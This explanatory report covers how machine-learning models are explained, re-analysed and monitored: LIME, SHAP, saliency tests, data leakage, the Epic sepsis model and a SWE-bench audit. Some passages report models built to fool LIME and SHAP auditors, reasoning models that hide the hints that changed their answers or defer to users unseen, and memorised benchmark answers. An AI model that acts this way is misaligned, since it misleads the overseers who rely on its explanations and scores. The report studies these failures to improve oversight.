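Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain a refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the bank's model on each. It then fits a simple model g to the answers, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The best g is the one that makes this sum small:

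Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

Here f is the bank's model, z is an altered copy of the original, π(z) increases as z gets closer to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity and can limit g to a few inputs. If g is linear, its weights are the explanation.

Such an explanation can expose a serious fault that an accuracy test does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

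A linear approximation fails if the model's score bends sharply even close to the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. They considered LIME fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in the procedure and cautioned against overlooking them.

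SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to the inputs of a model. The method reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, records how the expected score changes at each step, and averages the changes over every possible order. For input i, the result is

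φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( f(S and i) − f(S) )

where M is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of other inputs, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known.

With two inputs, anyone can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the bank's model gives these approval scores (the numbers are invented):

| Known about the applicant | Expected score |
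|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Her income | 0.40 |
| Her debts | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.20 |

If income comes first, it lowers the score by 0.10, and debts then lower it by 0.20. If debts come first, they lower it by 0.05, and income then lowers it by 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives −0.175 for income and −0.125 for debts. These effects add up to −0.30, the difference between her score and the average.

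Low income and high debts together lower her score by 0.15 more than the two would separately, and SHAP divides this extra loss equally between them. The −0.125 for debts is therefore a poor estimate of how much her score would rise if she paid them off. The model's average score for her income combined with other people's debts is 0.40, so reducing her debts to a typical level would raise her score by about 0.20. This is a mild case of the problem behind the impossibility theorems for attribution.

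The number of sets doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs, so in practice programs try only some of them. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if its weights for the altered copies follow a particular formula. The two methods are therefore closely related, and they share a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

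For images, an explanation is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most. The first of three influential tests of explanation methods, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), checked whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that explains why the trained network recognised one should change.

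When the researchers scrambled the network's layers, the maps made from the plain gradient and from GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were scrambled. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible, although many of the map's values had switched between positive and negative. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken this map for a sound explanation of a network that no longer worked.

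The team also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map cannot explain how a CT scan relates to its diagnosis if the map stays the same after the diagnoses are randomly shuffled among the scans. They also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

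Later evidence has weakened the case against individual methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the images. On pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The logic of the original test still holds, but passing it is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

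### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a model's outputs by running the model on artificial cases. LIME adds random noise to the inputs, while SHAP replaces some of them with values from other records, because most models cannot run with missing inputs. Either method can create an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. They then built a model that used a harmless input to decide on records the detector classed as artificial. For records classed as real, the model decided purely by race or, for a set of German loan applications, purely by gender. An inspector running LIME or SHAP would mostly see the harmless behaviour.

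The table shows how often the harmless input replaced race or gender as the most important one in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to deceive SHAP still made the same decision as the openly biased model.

| Data | Bias hidden from LIME | Bias hidden from SHAP | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending scores | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
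| German loan applications | 91% | 85% | 80% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, since the models built to deceive it made the same decisions as the biased ones in every test case. The researchers had put the bias there themselves, so they knew the explanations were false. The experiment doesn't show how many companies would build such models. But the weakness also matters for honest banks, because their LIME and SHAP explanations depend partly on how their models treat fictitious people.

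*SHLIME* (2025) proposed combining LIME and SHAP as a repair, and when it repeated the COMPAS experiment, some combinations were better at detecting the bias. But Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues had already found a different attack in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), which leaves the model unchanged and manipulates the records SHAP compares a case with. If every comparison applicant had the same low income as the woman in the example, SHAP would give income a value of zero, because replacing her income with theirs would change nothing. Laberge and colleagues chose their records more subtly, and in an audit of differences between groups they reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive input without being detected.

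An auditor can close off that second route by choosing the comparison records independently. The auditor doesn't need an explanation method for a model as crude as Slack's, because counting approvals for men and women among real applicants would reveal the bias.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether bankruptcy counted for or against refusing.

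The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets. One of their measures is the overlap between two lists of the k most important inputs:

agreement = (number of inputs on both lists) / k

Measuring the overlap between two methods' lists of top inputs can make the methods look more consistent than they are. The COMPAS data had seven inputs, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random lists of five out of seven must share at least 60% of their entries, and share about 71% on average. Rank correlation is more revealing because it compares the whole order. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants.

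The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which have 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where each word is an input. For images, disagreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and SHAP agreed closely when scoring whole patches of a picture (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because some, such as gradients and SHAP values, measure different things. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone has to act on one of the explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

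Researchers have made some progress in reducing disagreement between explanation methods. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes the disagreement to inputs that act in combination, like the income and debts above, and to inputs that are correlated in the data. It divides the cases into regions where these effects are small, and the methods agree better within each region. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead changes how the model is trained, so that developers can choose how much its explanations will disagree. Neither approach guarantees that explanations are faithful to the model, because methods that agree could share the same weakness, as LIME and SHAP do with artificial records.

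### Testing the reasoning that language models write

A language model can also write an explanation itself. Reasoning models write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which this text can be unfaithful, and a test for each:

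| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The answer is already settled, and the text only justifies it | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computing that writing allows, but the words don't reflect it | Alter or remove steps, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The choice of words carries hidden content | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

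Anthropic researchers used the first test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A model answers a question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If it switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models revealed the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, so someone reading the reasoning usually would not have learned what changed the answer.

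These rates come from tests with planted hints, so they don't measure how much everyday reasoning is false. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with freely available weights and found that their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that training a model by rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

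Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint provides no case to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar person who differed in at most two details, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

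( accuracy with explanation − accuracy without ) / ( 1 − accuracy without )

If predictions are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%.

Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider cannot get from its answers.

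But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

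The overall pattern doesn't suggest concealed bias, although that case looks like an example of it. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more often misleading if the next person differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had no clear effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had difficulty putting the most relevant factors into words. The tasks resemble a loan form, so the result is fairly relevant to banks. Even when an explanation leads to useful predictions, that doesn't prove it describes the calculation inside the model.

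Newer models show similarly mixed results. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed the facts of a case to see whether a model's decision would change as its stated reason implied. When the stated reason was a weighing of expected costs and benefits, decisions changed in the predicted direction 59% of the time for o3, 74% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. The samples are too small to rank the models. In the first stage of the experiment, 92% to 100% of all stated reasons were of this kind, so they hardly distinguished one decision from another. Some factors that substantially changed decisions did not appear in the explanations.

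Training can sometimes make a model's explanations more faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that judged a moral question differently because the user had stated an opinion, but did not mention that opinion in its reasoning. After training, the model wrote out the argument for its own view and then stated that it was deferring to the user. The answer was no more independent than before, but a reader could now see what had influenced it.

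Developers also measure monitorability, how well someone reading the reasoning can detect harmful behaviour. *Lie to Me* notes that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of its earlier models. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and that OpenAI and Anthropic measure faithfulness differently, which makes their models hard to compare.

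### Checking explanations against the network's internals

Because a model's account of its reasoning may be unfaithful, researchers can try to examine its internal activity directly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

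A reading of a model's internal activity could be mistaken, so researchers test it by changing that activity. When a language model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with the activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label for the activity, because a wrong reading would probably not have predicted the new answer. However, their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A bank that uses a model through a supplier's service also usually has no access to the model's internals.

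Researchers can test a model's written reasoning in a similar way. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a technique that removes the content of one reasoning step from the model's weights. If the answer stays the same, that step probably did not matter much.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions with serious consequences, developers should build models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Lundberg and Lee, who work on explaining complex models, partly agree, writing that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. With a scorecard, a refused applicant can see exactly how many points she lost for a missed payment. She doesn't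 need LIME or SHAP, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent the model.

Readable models appear to lose almost no accuracy when predicting reoffending. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that a linear model using only age and the number of earlier convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues, like Lundberg and Lee, assume that complex models often predict better, which is the usual objection to readable ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) replies that most developers never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know how much accuracy they would lose.

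An opaque model's advantage can also be illusory. The newsgroup classifier's 94% accuracy came partly from accidental features of the messages, and a developer who could read the model would have noticed them before relying on the figure. Readable models may not match complex ones everywhere, but a bank can find out whether they do for its own loans by building both and comparing them on the same held-out records.

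Slack and colleagues note that earlier work had shown bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because one input can stand in for another. For example, a scorecard that deducts points for certain postcodes may penalise an ethnic group without mentioning ethnicity.

The argument is harder to apply to images and language. A scorecard works because each line means something to the reader, while a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that if hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to a prediction, people cannot be expected to understand it even when they can inspect every weight. Rudin does include computer vision among the fields where readable models might replace opaque ones. But nobody has yet built a readable model that handles open-ended language tasks, such as summarising letters, as well as a large language model does. A bank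 could still use a language model to draft summaries of applicants' letters and a scorecard to decide on the loans.

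## Independent re-analysis of published and deployed models

The people who build a model usually also choose and run its tests and report the results. An outsider who doubts the results can rerun the original code, search the code and data for mistakes, or try the finished product on new cases. Rerunning the code is the weakest check because it repeats any mistake in the code. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) therefore call a finding reproducible only if others can get its code and data and the analysis is correct.

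### Eight kinds of data leakage

The most common mistake found in such checks is data leakage, as with the reminder letters in the bank's records, which would make defaults look easy to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers looked for errors in their own fields, and sorted the leaks into eight types. The examples in the table apply these types to the bank.

| Type of leakage | Example at the bank |
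|---|---|
| No separate test set | The bank measures accuracy on the loans it trained on |
| Preparing training and test data together | It fills in missing incomes with an average that includes the test loans |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | It keeps the inputs that best predict default, and only then sets test loans aside |
| Duplicates | The same loan appears in both sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | The model sees how many reminder letters a borrower received |
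| Test data older than training data | It trains on loans from 2025 and tests on loans from 2023 |
| Related cases in both sets | A borrower's first loan is in the training set and her second in the test set |
| Unrepresentative test set | It leaves borderline applicants out of the test |

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count the last type, biased sampling, as leakage. They include it because it also inflates measured accuracy through patterns that won't hold when the model is used.

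Their 2023 survey drew on 22 reviews from 17 fields, which had found errors affecting 294 papers. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has since grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. It was last updated in May 2024 and doesn't cover work published since then.

These counts cannot give an error rate for science as a whole, because they leave out fields that nobody reviewed and the results vary widely between reviews. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers that predict court decisions, while another found them in 18 of 122 papers in one branch of brain imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

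### How coin tosses can reach 92% accuracy

Choosing a model's inputs before splitting the data can inflate its test results, even though the model never trains on the test cases.

Suppose the bank has records of 100 past borrowers, with 5,000 yes-or-no details about each one, and every detail is a coin toss unrelated to repayment. Any one detail will match the outcome (yes for those who repaid, no for those who didn't) for about 50 of the 100 borrowers, give or take 5. But with 5,000 details, a few will match much better by luck. The best one will match for about 68 borrowers, and the best 21 will match for 64.6 on average.

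An analyst keeps those 21, then splits the borrowers at random into 50 for training and 50 for testing. The model predicts whatever the majority of the 21 details indicate. Each detail is right for about 64.6% of the borrowers in the test half too, because the analyst picked it using those borrowers. With p = 0.646, the chance that at least 11 of the 21 are right about a given test borrower is

Σ (k = 11 to 21) [ 21! / ( k! · (21 − k)! ) ] · pᵏ · (1 − p)²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92

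So the measured accuracy is about 92%, but on next month's applicants it will be 50%. If the analyst had split the borrowers first and chosen the details using only the training half, the test would have given about 50%.

The example is extreme, with 50 times as many details as borrowers, but data in genetics and brain imaging often have a similar imbalance. One review on Princeton University's list found this error in 23 of the 41 genomics papers it examined.

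### Re-running the civil-war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan tested whether leakage changes studies' conclusions as well as their performance figures by re-analysing studies that predict civil wars from facts such as a country's income and form of government. Several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, which political scientists had used for decades.

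A search found 124 papers, but only 12 focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of all 12 and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were clearly better. If four of the 12 papers had been picked at random, the chance of picking those four would have been 1 in 495.

One of the four papers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two had misused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and the last had included inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models performed no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the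 event happened than to one where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and according to Princeton University, no reader could have caught the errors from the text. The errors probably helped the papers get published there, since data leakage produces the kind of striking results that editors like.

Comparisons between models can be unconvincing even when the code is correct. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without reporting a significance test or margin of error. One of them tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war, and its reported AUC of 0.85 could plausibly have been anything from 0.66 to 0.95.

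### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

A model can also pass a test on data kept properly separate from its training data by learning what researchers call a shortcut, an irrelevant feature that correlates with the label throughout the data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a pre-pandemic case in which models that detected pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did not carry over to another hospital because the two produced their images in slightly different ways.

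COVID-19 made this much worse. In early 2020 researchers were in a hurry, and many of them built training sets by combining X-rays of infected patients from new collections with X-rays of uninfected people from older archives. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, a model that identifies the source will classify every image correctly without using any information from the lungs. It will also be right on held-out images, because they have the same flaw. In a hospital where all the images come from the same machine, its predictions will be no better than chance.

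In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee tested whether neural networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays rely on features unrelated to the disease. They trained networks like the published ones on the same kinds of public data. The networks were almost perfect on held-out images from the original sources but much less accurate on images from elsewhere. Saliency maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers use to mark a patient's left or right side.

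Saliency maps can mislead, as the experiments with scrambled networks showed. The drop in accuracy at other hospitals is stronger evidence and doesn't depend on these maps. This drop also differs from the variation between random seeds, because every retrained copy is likely to learn the same shortcut. The remedy is to test the model on images from a hospital that contributed no training data, which anyone with such images can do.

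### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, is one of the most widely used products to be re-analysed. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Its model recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

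In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model flagged 843 of those and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not already received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

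The two AUC figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained that way learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. Singh objected to what Epic had measured and did not accuse it of miscalculating.

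Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply. The company objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also presented the 183 patients as a benefit because staff might otherwise have missed them.

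The complaint about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The threshold was also within the range Epic recommended. The complaint about tuning is harder to dismiss, since testing an untuned model can't show how well a tuned one would do.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then measured how much of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The model used antibiotics among its inputs, and a prescription for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection. In 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, the AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 0.47, about the same as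 chance, when they also dropped scores from after treatment or tests for sepsis had begun. Early scores are based on less information, which may account for some of the fall, but the deployed model has the same problem as the reminder-letter example.

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic had begun work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the critical study came out. The new version is a different type of model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had adjusted the new version, and it outperformed the old one at every site. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

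| Version | Who measured | Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Epic's own definition of sepsis | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Highest before sepsis | 0.63 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues | Highest before treatment | 0.47 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Highest before sepsis, four sites | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Highest before sepsis, four sites | 0.82–0.92 |

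This time the researchers' results agreed with Epic's figures. The new model also kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. False alarms are still a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a setting copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. At Michigan, the study excluded 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the definition within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

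A model with a good AUC for the whole stay can still give nurses on the ward many false alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version, without local adjustment, in two ways on the same 31,951 stays. The usual method takes one score per patient, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they judged the model hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

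The usual method overstates the model's performance because it ignores early false alarms in patients who develop sepsis days later. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues got better hourly results in 2026, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. The local adjustment may partly explain the improvement.

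The two studies are hard to reconcile on whether hospitals should silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend doing so for a while after the first alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing them for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm muted a later correct one. Neither study measured whether the alarm saves lives.

### Did ChatGPT get worse?

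Epic's customers knew that they were getting a new model, but a company that offers an online chatbot can change the underlying model overnight without changing the chatbot's name. In the spring of 2023, many users suspected that ChatGPT had become worse.

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. The June version of GPT-4, the stronger model, was far less accurate than the March version at saying whether a number was prime, and less of the code it wrote ran without changes.

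Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had done the survey of leakage, objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the original test was prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, though neither could do any mathematics. GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". The coding results also reflected a change in behaviour, because the June version put formatting marks around its programs and the test counted any program with these marks as broken, even if it worked without them.

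Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and GPT-4 still did much worse in June. They traced part of the fall to the model no longer working step by step when asked to. That is also a change in behaviour, since a model that skips its working may still be able to do it. So the objection stands, but changed behaviour can be a failure for anyone who depends on a deployed system, whether or not the model has kept the ability, as it was for a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically and broke in June.

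Two snapshots also can't show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions from 21 test sets, both monthly and daily.

Business customers can now usually request a dated version of a model by name. The model then stays the same until the customer moves to a newer version or the supplier retires the old one, and the customer can rerun a fixed set of questions before switching. A dated name fixes only the model, so a fault in the supplier's serving software can still alter the answers.

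Such reruns need more questions than people often expect. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. For the difference between two versions tested on separate sets of 500, it is 2.5 points, so a drop of less than about 5 points could be chance. Using the same questions for both versions is more sensitive, because only the changed answers matter. Suppose 30 answers go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a net loss of 20 answers, or 4 points. If the model had not changed, each of the 40 switches would be about equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would typically be √40, or about 6. The observed difference of 20 is more than three times that, so the drop is very probably real. The tester should also run the old version twice, since some answers change between runs of the same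 model.

### An audit of a coding benchmark

A fixed set of public test questions eventually becomes unreliable, because the questions and answers end up in the training data of later models. Differences in the models' scores then partly reflect what each model has memorised.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source programming projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a change that must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed the bad ones. Most model developers reported scores on it.

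OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function called get_annotation, and others checked for features missing from the description.

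The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct answers make models fail, so flawed problems were bound to be overrepresented in that sample. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 problems have flaws that did not stop o3 from passing.

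OpenAI also found signs of memorisation. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. To investigate, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given little more than its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have hinted at them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints.

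Unfair tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, both by unknown amounts for any particular model. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, came from better programming.

This was hardly an independent audit, since OpenAI built the benchmark and competes on it. But it published examples, including some that reflected badly on its own model, and anyone can check them against the public problems. It recommended using a successor, SWE-bench Pro, instead. NeuronFeed, a small news site, reports that OpenAI soon found serious flaws in about 30% of the successor's 731 public problems.

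### Systems that outsiders cannot reach

All of these checks required access. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital was a customer and had the scores in its records. Epic told TechTarget that administrators can see the model's full formula on their systems and that customers can look up its accuracy on a company website. Patients can do neither, nor can researchers at a university without a hospital that uses Epic.

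Published research is often no easier to check. Kapoor and Narayanan limited their civil-war re-analysis to papers with complete code and data available, and they note that journals often don't require authors to disclose either during review. They propose that authors answer 21 questions about possible data leakage. The answers would make a false claim easier to challenge, but nobody could verify them without the code and data.

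Anyone who pays can use a commercial chat model, but only while the supplier keeps it running. Once the supplier withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it.

The bank's loan model would be even harder to re-analyze. If the law allowed it, an outsider could submit invented applications and see which ones the bank approves. This might reveal that trivial edits change the decision, but the outsider couldn't measure the model's accuracy because only the bank has the repayment records.

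## Monitoring of systems in operation

Outsiders who re-analyse a model usually work from a sample of its past decisions. The operator can record every request and answer as they happen, and can therefore notice a failure that began last week. But the operator often can't record whether the answers were right, and this causes much of the difficulty of monitoring.

### How operators watch a live model

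Operators often release a change to a small share of users before everyone else gets it, a practice called a canary release. The bank could send 2% of applications to its April model and the rest to the January version, compare the two groups, and withdraw the new model before it did much damage. But a small trial catches only large faults. With 2,000 people in the trial and a normal approval rate of 70%, chance alone typically moves the rate by about one percentage point, so a fault that changed one decision in 200 would be indistinguishable from chance.

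Operators also run the same test inputs through the live system repeatedly. The bank could keep 1,000 invented applications and score them every night. Since these inputs never change, any change in the scores must come from the model, the software or the hardware. However, the test covers only the kinds of applicant found among those 1,000 applications.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if users notice them. An applicant refused by a bank rarely knows that it would have approved her a week earlier.

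Operators compare current inputs with past ones. They do not need the correct answers to do this, so a bank can make the comparison the day applications arrive.

### The population stability index

Lenders often summarise such a comparison in one number, the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts a past group of applicants into bands, for example by income or by model score, sorts the current group into the same bands, and calculates

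PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln( aᵢ / eᵢ )

where eᵢ is the past share of applicants in band i, aᵢ is the current share and ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share hasn't changed adds zero. Any other band adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

| Income band | Last year | This month | Contribution to PSI |
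|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln(0.90) = 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln(0.67) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.130 |

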